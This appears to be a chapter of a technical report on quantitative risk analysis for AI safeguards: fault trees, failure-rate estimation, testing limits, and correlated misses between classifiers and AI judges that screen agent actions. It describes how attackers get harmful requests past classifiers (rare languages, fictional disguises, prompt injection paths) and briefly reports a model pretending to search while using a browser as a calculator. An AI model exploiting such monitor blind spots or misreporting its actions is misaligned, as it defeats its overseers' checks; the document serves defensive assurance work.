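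A binary decision diagram (BDD) gives the exact probability of harm without a list of cut sets. It works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, one for each basic event. For the example, the questions could come in the order R, C, I, O, G, S, N. The chart ends with no harm if R did not happen, and with harm if R and C both happened. Each route through the chart excludes all the others, so the probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful routes. The route through R and C contributes 0.001, the route through R, I and O without C contributes 0.0002475, and the routes through the gate contribute about 0.000148, which gives a total of 0.001395.

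The order of the questions can decide whether a diagram is usable. Suppose a larger stack has ten pairs of safeguards, and harm occurs when both members of any pair fail. If the diagram covers one pair at a time, it needs 20 questions, because once a pair has held, later questions don't depend on whether one of its members failed. If it covers the first member of every pair and then all the second members, it has to record which of the ten first members failed, which takes 2,046 questions. Sinnamon (1996) helped to develop the method for fault trees and tested it on benchmark examples. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) cites later work on choosing an order, including an attempt to use neural networks.

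For six safeguards, the exact figure hardly matters because it differs from the sum by 0.3%, which is less than the uncertainty in the inputs. It matters more when failures are likely. Suppose an expert attacker raises R to 0.9, I and O to 0.5, and C to 0.3. The cut-set probabilities then add up to about 0.50, while the exact value is about 0.43. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise using both methods, because the diagram is more precise but the cut sets show an engineer what to fix.

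### Which failures matter most

Importance measures rank the basic events. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. Two other measures are based on recalculating the total risk, one as if the event never happened and the other as if it always did. Birnbaum's measure is the difference between these two recalculated risks.

| Event | Share of risk | Risk if it never happens | Risk if it always happens |
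|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100% | 0 | 0.014 |
| C | 71% | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| I or O (each) | 18% | 0.00115 | 0.0061 |
| G | 11% | 0.00125 | 0.0027 |
| S | 7% | 0.0013 | 0.011 |
| N | 4% | 0.00135 | 0.011 |

R is in every cut set, so the total is proportional to R. The shares are more dependable than the total because R cancels out of them. C accounts for 71% of the total whether R is 0.1 or 0.9. RC remains the largest cut set as long as C is above 0.0025, the probability that both classifiers miss for separate reasons. To decide what to work on first, the company only needs to know whether C is above that value. Stamatelatos and colleagues likewise say that relative importances are generally less uncertain than absolute ones. They also report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the risk.

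Different measures of importance can rank the same safeguard very differently. Sandbox failures account for only 7% of the risk, so perfecting the sandbox would hardly help. But if it stopped working, the risk would rise eightfold. The company should therefore spend little on improving the sandbox and much more on making sure that nobody switches it off.

Leaving out a safeguard such as the sandbox is not always conservative. In the earlier calculation, where all four safeguards had to fail, the company could drop S because removing an input from an AND gate can only raise the estimate. In the corrected tree, S is under an OR gate, where removing an input can only lower the estimate, in this case from 0.0014 to 0.0013. To give the sandbox no credit, the company has to set S to 1, which raises the estimate to 0.011.

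### Event trees, bow-ties and attack-defence trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts with an initial event and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The branches depend on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. Analysts often combine the two methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard in it.

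An event tree makes it harder to overlook dependence, because each branch needs a probability given everything that came before. In the example, the output classifier misses about 6% of cases on its own, but about 21% of the sessions that the input classifier has already missed, because many of those sessions exploit the shared weakness. A fault tree can hold the same information if the engineer carefully words the events under an AND gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues do this for an explosion on a spacecraft. Their three events are a fuel leak, the leak being large enough given that there is one, and ignition given a leak of that size.

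A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) uses the diagram in interviews with developers of AI agents. Each participant chose a risk they had tried to reduce, placed it in the centre and filled in its causes, consequences and controls. The format is easy to explain and good for collecting knowledge from people who do not work in safety, but drawing the diagram does not reduce the number of combinations of failures.

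Security engineers use attack-defence trees, in which the top event is an attacker's goal and the defences attach to the steps they make harder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents three for a hypothetical healthcare assistant based on a language model. The attacker's goals were to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records and block access to them. On each attack path, the attacker first had to gain a foothold, such as a stolen login, and then carry out the attack, such as by inserting malicious instructions into the model's input.

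Each step is scored for how easily an attacker could carry it out, using an established scale for software vulnerabilities. An OR gate takes the highest score among its inputs because the attacker can choose the easiest option, while an AND gate takes the lowest because the attacker must complete every step, including the hardest. In the malicious-instructions path, the five possible footholds scored between 2.07 and 3.89 and the attack itself scored 3.89, so the whole path scored 3.89. Measures against all the footholds lowered the path's score to 1.62, and measures against the attack step alone lowered it to 2.22. Doing both gave 1.62 again, because gaining a foothold was still the hardest step and the measures against the attack step did not make it any harder.

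The method suits early design, when a company has no failure data, and it identifies points that many attacks pass through. But the scores rank attacks and are not probabilities, so the company cannot add them up and compare the total with a limit on risk. Many attack paths also received the same overall severity, about 7.5 out of 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to the coarse scale and to their focus on attacks that are easy to launch over a network. They took the scores from published vulnerabilities in other software, adapting the nearest match when an attack was specific to language models. A model that resists malicious instructions well would therefore start with the same score as one that resists them badly.

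The rule for AND gates can also change which problems the company works on first. Applied to the example's probabilities, it would rank RIO first, at 0.05, and RC only joint second, at 0.01, because it doesn't account for RIO needing a third failure. Multiplying the probabilities instead makes RC four times as likely as RIO. A company using the rule would therefore work on the two classifiers' separate errors before their shared weakness, even though the shared weakness is the more likely cause of failure.

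### Fault trees for learned safeguards

The logic of a fault tree applies to learned safeguards just as it does to mechanical parts such as valves. If an answer can get out only when both classifiers miss it, the algebra that reduces 49 harmful combinations to four still works. The probabilities, the list of basic events and the division into working and failed states are less certain to carry over.

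Engineers disagree about whether to attach probabilities to fault trees. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) considers full probabilistic analysis impractical for language-model systems, particularly against attackers who adapt. It recommends using fault trees qualitatively. Touzet and colleagues favor numbers because numbers make it possible to compare risks and see where safeguards are most needed, but they warn against trusting a figure just because it looks precise. They also note that an attacker can learn from 100 failed attempts before making the next, so treating attempts as independent understates the risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which assessors estimate broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. These bands widen quickly when multiplied. If R and C could each be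 three times higher or lower than the invented values, RC could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.009. A company with estimates this uncertain could still use the tree to choose between improvements, but it could hardly claim to have shown that the risk is below 0.002.

The list of basic events is a more serious problem, because no calculation can reveal a cut set that nobody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI systems can generate new routes to failure, and that engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates as they can a power grid. In the example, R is a single basic event that covers everything the model might do wrong. The gate above S and N includes two exits, but the model might find a third, for instance by writing a harmful script into a file that an employee later runs, and each missing exit makes the estimate too low.

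A company that followed two of the usual rules for building fault trees would leave out most of what its AI safeguards are meant to prevent. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise engineers to leave out human errors of commission, where a person does something unforeseen, because the possible actions are almost unlimited. They also generally leave out conditions that the system was not designed for. But an AI agent that takes an unauthorised action is making much the same kind of error as that person, and a hostile user deliberately creates conditions the designers did not plan for. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a calculated probability of one in a billion or lower generally means the analysts have missed likelier ways for the harm to happen. They also suggest checking the tree against records of past failures, which for an AI company could include incident reports and successful test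 attacks.

The division into working and failed states is easiest to defend for a single case. A classifier either blocks a request or lets it through. Over a whole session, it may block seven requests and miss three, and the main model may give an answer that is only partly useful to an attacker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that reliability may decline gradually, and that one safeguard can compensate for another, as when restricted access leaves less for a monitor to catch. The company can keep the two states if it defines failure strictly, for example by counting I as failed if even one harmful request in the session gets through. This is conservative, but it makes failure more likely in longer sessions, so the company cannot use a probability measured on single requests directly in the tree. Cut sets also rely on the assumption that an extra failure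 never prevents harm, which may not hold when one safeguard makes another worse.

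## What a failure rate means for a learned safeguard

The fault tree included a probability of failure for each of the two classifiers, but classifiers don't fail at random the way worn valves do. A classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so its probability of failure depends on what people type as much as on the classifier. If the company's tests differ from its users' requests, the probability it puts into the tree may be badly wrong.

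### Random and systematic failure

Engineers call a failure random when wear or physical variation determines when it happens, so two identical valves may fail years apart. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Engineers still describe these failures with probabilities because they don't know every input that triggers a fault and don't know which inputs users will supply (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

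The number of known faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. Similarly, a company that has patched 100 jailbreaks still doesn't know how often harmful requests get through.

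The main model's refusals (R) add another kind of chance, because the model samples its answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced something harmful, depending on the model. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge scored the answers, and sampling that many magnifies its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests as dangerous even for a perfectly safe model. The judge was probably more accurate than that, since one model's total was only 17.9%, but the higher figures should still be treated with some caution. For R, then, each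 request has its own probability of failure, and testing the request once reveals little about that probability.

### The same classifier with different failure rates

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the probability of dangerous failure on demand, which is the probability that a safeguard fails when something calls on it. In a simple version that Zhao sets out,

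failure probability = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × F(x).

P(x) is the probability that the next input is x. F(x) is 1 if the safeguard fails on x and 0 otherwise, though for R it can be anything in between. Engineers call the full set of values P(x) the operational profile. It describes the users, and changing it changes the failure probability even if the safeguard stays the same.

Suppose every hostile session in the example system contains one harmful request, of one of three kinds. The input classifier (I) has a miss rate for each kind, and these rates are the same in March and April, but the mix of requests changes because users have heard that rare languages work well.

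| Kind of harmful request | Miss rate of I | Share in March | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| Disguised as fiction | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| In a rare language | 50% | 2% | 30% |
| Overall miss rate | | 6% | 24% |

The overall miss rate quadruples without any change to the classifier. The effect on the fault tree is worse if the rare-language misses are the shared weakness C, which the output classifier misses too. The probability of C was 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 in March, the value used in the tree, and is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in April. The cut set RC alone rises to 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, more than ten times the tree's previous total.

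Real models show similar differences between kinds of task. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the easier set would see about 87% correct answers, while a user who drew only 10% from it would see about 59%.

A list of topics is too coarse for a profile, because wording also matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective attacks. Some rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from less than one in a million to about one in five. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the probability of a rare behaviour as a property of a model and a prompt distribution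 together. The researchers caution that their own figures come from artificially generated prompts and should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The company also has to say whether its failure rate is per hostile session or per session of any kind. The fault tree's estimate was 1.4 harmful sessions per thousand hostile ones. If one session in 10,000 is hostile, the company could truthfully report a rate of 1.4 per ten million sessions, which sounds much safer. At ten million sessions a day, both rates amount to 1.4 harmful sessions daily.

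### How much testing can show

Suppose a safeguard passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The company needs about 3,000 clean tests to support a bound of 0.001, about 3 million for one in a million, and about 3 billion for one in a billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

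A miss rate as high as 6% is easy to measure. If a safeguard misses 180 of 3,000 test requests, its miss rate on requests of that kind is probably between 5% and 7%. Measurement becomes difficult when the safety argument needs a very low rate, because the test then needs many more requests. Running 3 million texts through a classifier may be easy, but writing 3 million realistic harmful requests and checking the results is hard.

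The tests must also be independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the company writes 100 requests and has a program reword each one 30 times, it has 3,000 tests. But if all versions of a request pass or fail together, a run with no failures counts as only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. More tests also cannot correct a wrong profile, since even three million requests in plain English would not show how the safeguard handles rare languages.

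Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, set out the classic form of this limit in the early 1990s. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains it with aircraft, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Bayes' rule gives this figure if every failure rate was equally likely at the start. Supporting the aircraft failure rate by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

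### What prior confidence adds

Regulators nevertheless approve aircraft, because engineers also examine the design and have reasons to believe that it contains few or no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this belief with test results. Let c be the engineers' confidence that the system has no relevant fault, and let q be the unknown chance that a faulty system would pass n tests anyway. After n clean tests, the chance of another n is

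[c + (1 − c)q²] / [c + (1 − c)q].

Nobody knows q, so the method uses the value that gives the worst result. If c is 95%, the worst case is q ≈ 0.49, and the chance of another n clean runs is still 98.7%, compared with 50% for testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say that with this much prior confidence, n hours without failure make it likely that the next 10n will be failure-free too.

They combine this with what they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type needs assurance only for its first year, perhaps 100,000 hours across a small fleet, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that. Each year of safe operation then supports assurance for the next year, which involves more flying hours. The method depends on the future resembling the past, and an update to the system or a change in its use can make that assumption false. An AI company that replaces its model every few months would have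 to keep justifying it.

Prior confidence is also much harder to justify for learned safeguards. The company knows that safeguard I misses some harmful requests, so its confidence that I has no faults is zero. Setting c to 0 reduces the formula to q, which can be anything between 0 and 1, so in the worst case the clean tests guarantee nothing. The company could make a weaker claim, such as that I's miss rate is below 1%, but it would need some reason apart from the tests to believe this. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody understands how trained networks work internally well enough to provide one. By contrast, engineers can inspect the design of the sandbox (S) and the network rules (N), and might reasonably be 95% confident that a particular kind of fault is absent.

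### Estimating rare failures

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures from fewer tests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which takes three steps:

1. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often.
2. They sample answers from this copy and have the judge score them.
3. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered copy.

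For example, if the altered copy gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence in the copy's samples counts as 0.0005 of a failure. The average is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, which is the original rate, but the researchers see the answer once in five samples instead of once in 10,000. On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to inputs, sampling the kinds on which the model fails most often and correcting for this. It reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%.

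Developers can also use test results to forecast risk over many more queries than they tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each of several hundred queries was to produce dangerous information, and looked at the ten most dangerous. On a suitable scale, the danger of the worst query rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers extended the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low about a third of the time, so a company would need to add a margin before using them as conservative simplifications.

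These methods make better use of each test, but someone still has to choose the profile. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took their profile from real use. They cut ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations in total. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with the rates after release.

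Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7, a factor of 21. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the recent behaviour of ordinary users is a fairly good guide to how they will behave with the next model. Forecasts based on an older public collection of conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on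 recent traffic.

OpenAI now uses these simulations alongside red-teaming (having people or programs attack the model to find failures) and other checks before release. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Attackers who search for failures

All these estimates assume that users' requests will come from the same profile as the tests. An attacker who adapts breaks this assumption by choosing each request after seeing how the safeguards handled the last one. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks, or even accidental changes in the inputs, can make failures much more common.

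Suppose a user of the example system keeps sending unrelated harmful requests, and I misses each with probability 6%. On average, the user needs about 17 attempts to get one past I. The user can then reuse that request, so the 6% applies only until the first success, and someone who learns from each blocked attempt will need fewer than 17. Red-teaming does not supply the missing failure rate, because red-teamers look for failures deliberately. Eshra and colleagues point out that it shows where a model fails but not how often.

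Against such an attacker, a more useful measure is the effort needed to defeat the safeguard. The company might record how many hours a skilled team with stated tools and access needs to find an input that works reliably, then compare that with the time and skill that real attackers are likely to have. This measure also reflects defences that a failure rate does not. For example, closing accounts makes the search slower and more expensive without changing the miss rate. If the company closes an account after five blocked requests, someone who sends unrelated requests has a 27% chance of getting one past I before the account is closed, and will need about four accounts on average.

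However, measured effort can overstate how much effort an attacker would need. If the company's testers needed 40 hours, someone more skilled might need four, and once anyone publishes a working attack, the effort falls to almost nothing. The company could allow for this by adding a safety margin or repeating the exercise with different teams (a later section discusses how testers record effort across the whole stack). A safeguard without any faults would avoid the problem, because there would be no working attack to find. Confidence that the sandbox has no way out is therefore worth more against an attacker than a low measured rate of escape.

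### Standards and critical systems

Standards for learned components cover much more than a failure rate. The University of York's AMLAS guidance has six stages, from defining the component's safety role to deploying it, with an argument pattern for each. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements, controls on training and test data, and an argument connecting the evidence to the requirements. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true.

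Such an indicator could help check the assumption that users' harmful requests resemble the company's tests. It would have to use the requests that I blocks, because the company cannot see the ones that I misses. In the table above, requests in rare languages rise from about 1% of blocked harmful requests in March to 20% in April. With a threshold of 5%, the company would have learned that its estimate for I was out of date. The indicator works only for changes that someone thought to track, and a new kind of request that I never blocks would not affect it.

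Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the usual evidence about AI models is enough for dangerous uses. They call assurance weak if it can support a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest at one in a million and strong at one in a billion. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they write that random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks "deliver very low confidence" because nobody understands how a learned component works in detail. They argue that a company cannot reach the higher levels by doing more of the same tests, so critical systems need different methods of development and justification.

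For many kinds of harm, a chatbot may not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, since one harmful answer rarely kills anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby call their levels speculative, and say that the right ones depend on how many systems are in use and how much damage each could do. The argument for a looser standard is weaker for the risks that AI companies write safety cases about, such as help with biological weapons, where one success might be catastrophic.

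Their solution is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. This suits the unauthorised-action pathway, where the gate, the sandbox and the network rules are all ordinary code. The harmful-answer pathway has no such guard, because recognising dangerous information in free text takes a trained model. A second classifier can make that pathway safer, but the company cannot say by how much until it knows how often both classifiers fail together.

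## Safeguards that fail together

If the input and output classifiers each miss 5% of harmful requests, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 5%, depending on how much their misses overlap. This overlap matters more when there are more safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together in one case in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

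### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate of two safeguards is the share of harmful cases that both let through. To derive it, let X₁ equal 1 when the input classifier (I) misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the output classifier (O). The averages of X₁ and X₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both classifiers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so here

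covariance = P(both miss) − p₁p₂.

The correlation r is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), so

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If the classifiers are independent, r is zero and only p₁p₂ remains. Everything after the plus sign is the cost of correlation.

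If we ignore the shared weakness C in the example system and take 5% as each classifier's whole miss rate, then p₁p₂ is 0.0025 and the square root is 0.0475. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate, to about 0.007. With r = 0.43, it is about 0.023, nine times the independent figure. This correlation is realistic, since Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured one of that size between two AI judges.

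Correlation between safeguards raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each safeguard is more reliable. If two classifiers each missed one request in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses would raise the joint miss rate from one in a million to about one in 10,000. A company that claims a very low risk therefore needs much better evidence of independence than one that claims a moderate risk.

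The company can easily detect strong correlation by running the same harmful requests through both classifiers and counting the ones that both miss. With 1,000 requests, it should expect two or three joint misses if the classifiers are independent and about 23 if r is 0.43.

A low correlation r between two safeguards' misses can be misleading when their miss rates differ. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of cases and another misses 20%. At most 1% of cases can get past both, so r cannot exceed about 0.2. At that value, the weaker safeguard misses every case that the better one misses.

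Correlations between pairs of safeguards also do not determine how often three safeguards fail together. If three safeguards each miss half of all cases and every pair is independent, the share of cases that all three miss can be anywhere from zero to one in four. It would be one in eight if all three were independent together. The company therefore has to count the cases that the main model's refusals (R), I and O all let through. For example, if R fails with probability 0.1 and both classifiers fail together with probability 0.023, a dangerous answer gets out with probability 0.0023 when R is independent of the pair. A correlation of 0.2 between R and the pair would raise that to about 0.011.

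### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who work with physical equipment usually model joint failure with a beta factor. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once, such as a flood or a manufacturing fault, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two components that each fail with probability p,

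P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Adding more copies cannot reduce the probability that they all fail together below βp. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, either two or twenty copies would all fail together about once in 10,000 cases.

The fault tree's C works the same way. Each classifier misses about 6% of hostile sessions in total, and C accounts for one percentage point of that, so β is about 17%. When failures are rare, β and r are nearly equal, and here r is about 0.16. C and r describe the same overlap, so the company should not include both in one calculation.

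Engineers can estimate β for physical parts from past failures and from how well the parts are separated. For learned safeguards, β also depends on what users type. In the earlier example of changing traffic, rare-language requests made up about 17% of the input classifier's misses in March and about 63% in April. If the output classifier also misses those requests, β equals these percentages.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that one correlation figure could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies from input to input. They built their model around that variation.

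### Requests that are hard for every classifier

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers who could all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose program would fail on x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. Now pick two programmers at random who have never met. Both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

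P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If θ is the probability that a separately written program fails on a given input, then the probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is (average of θ)² plus the variance of θ. The first term is the probability of a joint failure if the programs were independent. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, so separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

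The same calculation works for classifiers. Suppose that O has the same miss rates as I on the three kinds of request in the March traffic, and that the two classifiers miss independently within each kind.

| Kind of harmful request | Share of requests | Each classifier misses | Both miss | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 90% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Disguised as fiction | 8% | 40% | 16% | 1.28% |
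| In a rare language | 2% | 50% | 25% | 0.50% |
| All requests | 100% | 6% | | 1.8% |

The true joint miss rate is five times the 0.36% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. Fiction accounts for 70% of the joint misses. The fault tree counts only the rare-language misses as shared, so it would leave out most of the overlap. A third classifier of the same sort would reduce the joint miss rate to about 0.76%, compared with 0.02% if the classifiers failed independently.

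The company can improve its estimate by multiplying within each kind of request and then adding up the results, as the table does. This is still not a conservative simplification. Some fictional disguises are harder to detect than others, and if both classifiers tend to miss the same ones, the true figure for fiction is above 16%.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions built by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts this for AI models that write and check software. With separate difficulties θ₁ and θ₂,

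P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two safeguards can do better than independence. Suppose the company replaced O with a classifier that misses 6.5% of plain English requests but only 1.5% of the other two kinds. It would still miss 6% overall, but the joint miss rate would fall from 1.8% to 0.18%, half the independent figure. (Choosing unlike safeguards is the subject of a later section.)

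Ghanem argues that companies and standards bodies often judge independence by the wrong evidence. Under verification standards, a checker counts as independent if it belongs to a different organisation from the developer. But two organisations can meet this test while licensing the same AI model or training their own models on the same public text, and so share the same blind spots. He proposes measuring the overlap for each pair by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the example classifiers at r = 0.43, this ratio would be about nine.

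### Programs that people and AI models wrote separately

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the classic test of independence. Engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs in Airbus A310 flight controls and Swedish railway signals, on the assumption that the programs in a pair would seldom fail on the same input.

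Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs to the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

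The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest.

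*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students, using the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the 200 tests were then run on the million tests. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

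Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or with different coding tools. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was one geometric mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

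Ron and colleagues found that combining programs still helped. When they formed every possible group of three and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the benefit of voting with what it would be if programs failed independently. According to Ghanem's summary of its results for 224 problems and 12 models, groups of five achieved less than half of the benefit that independent programs would.

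A stack of safeguards can gain more from a given amount of diversity than these experiments suggest. A vote among three programs fails when two of them fail, whereas a harmful request has to get past every safeguard on its pathway. The stack also produces more false alarms, because any one safeguard can block a harmless request.

Safeguards have a specification too, usually a written policy on what counts as harmful. If the policy is unclear about some kind of request, classifiers trained on labels that follow it may all miss such requests, even if the classifiers are built on different base models.

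### One set of rules and four AI judges

Programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile do a very different job from an AI model's safeguards, so their correlations cannot be carried over to the example system. Yang tested safeguards much closer to that system's, which inspect an AI agent's proposed actions before they take effect. He used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the safeguards should block. One safeguard was a fixed set of 174 rules that search for patterns in an action's text. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and return a verdict. One judge came from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

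The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did (seven actions). Another judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did (29 actions). By the formula for joint misses, the correlation between their misses was 0.43.

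Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, the number n satisfies

gⁿ = joint miss rate, so n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln g.

For the two judges, 0.105ⁿ = 0.052 gives n = 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and one judge, n was 2.06. The example classifiers, with r = 0.43 and miss rates of 5%, would count as 1.26 independent layers.

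The value of n is harder to interpret when safeguards have different miss rates. If one safeguard misses 1% of cases and another misses 20%, n is at least 1.48, even if the second misses every case the first misses. Yang therefore reports this minimum alongside each result.

The judges could also escalate an action to a human. An escalation counts as a catch only if someone reviews the action before it takes effect. Yang had no data on reviewers, so he calculated every result twice, once counting escalations as catches and once not.

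| Stack | Equivalent layers if escalations count as caught | Equivalent layers if escalations count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The figures for the largest stack are rough because all five safeguards missed only two actions together.

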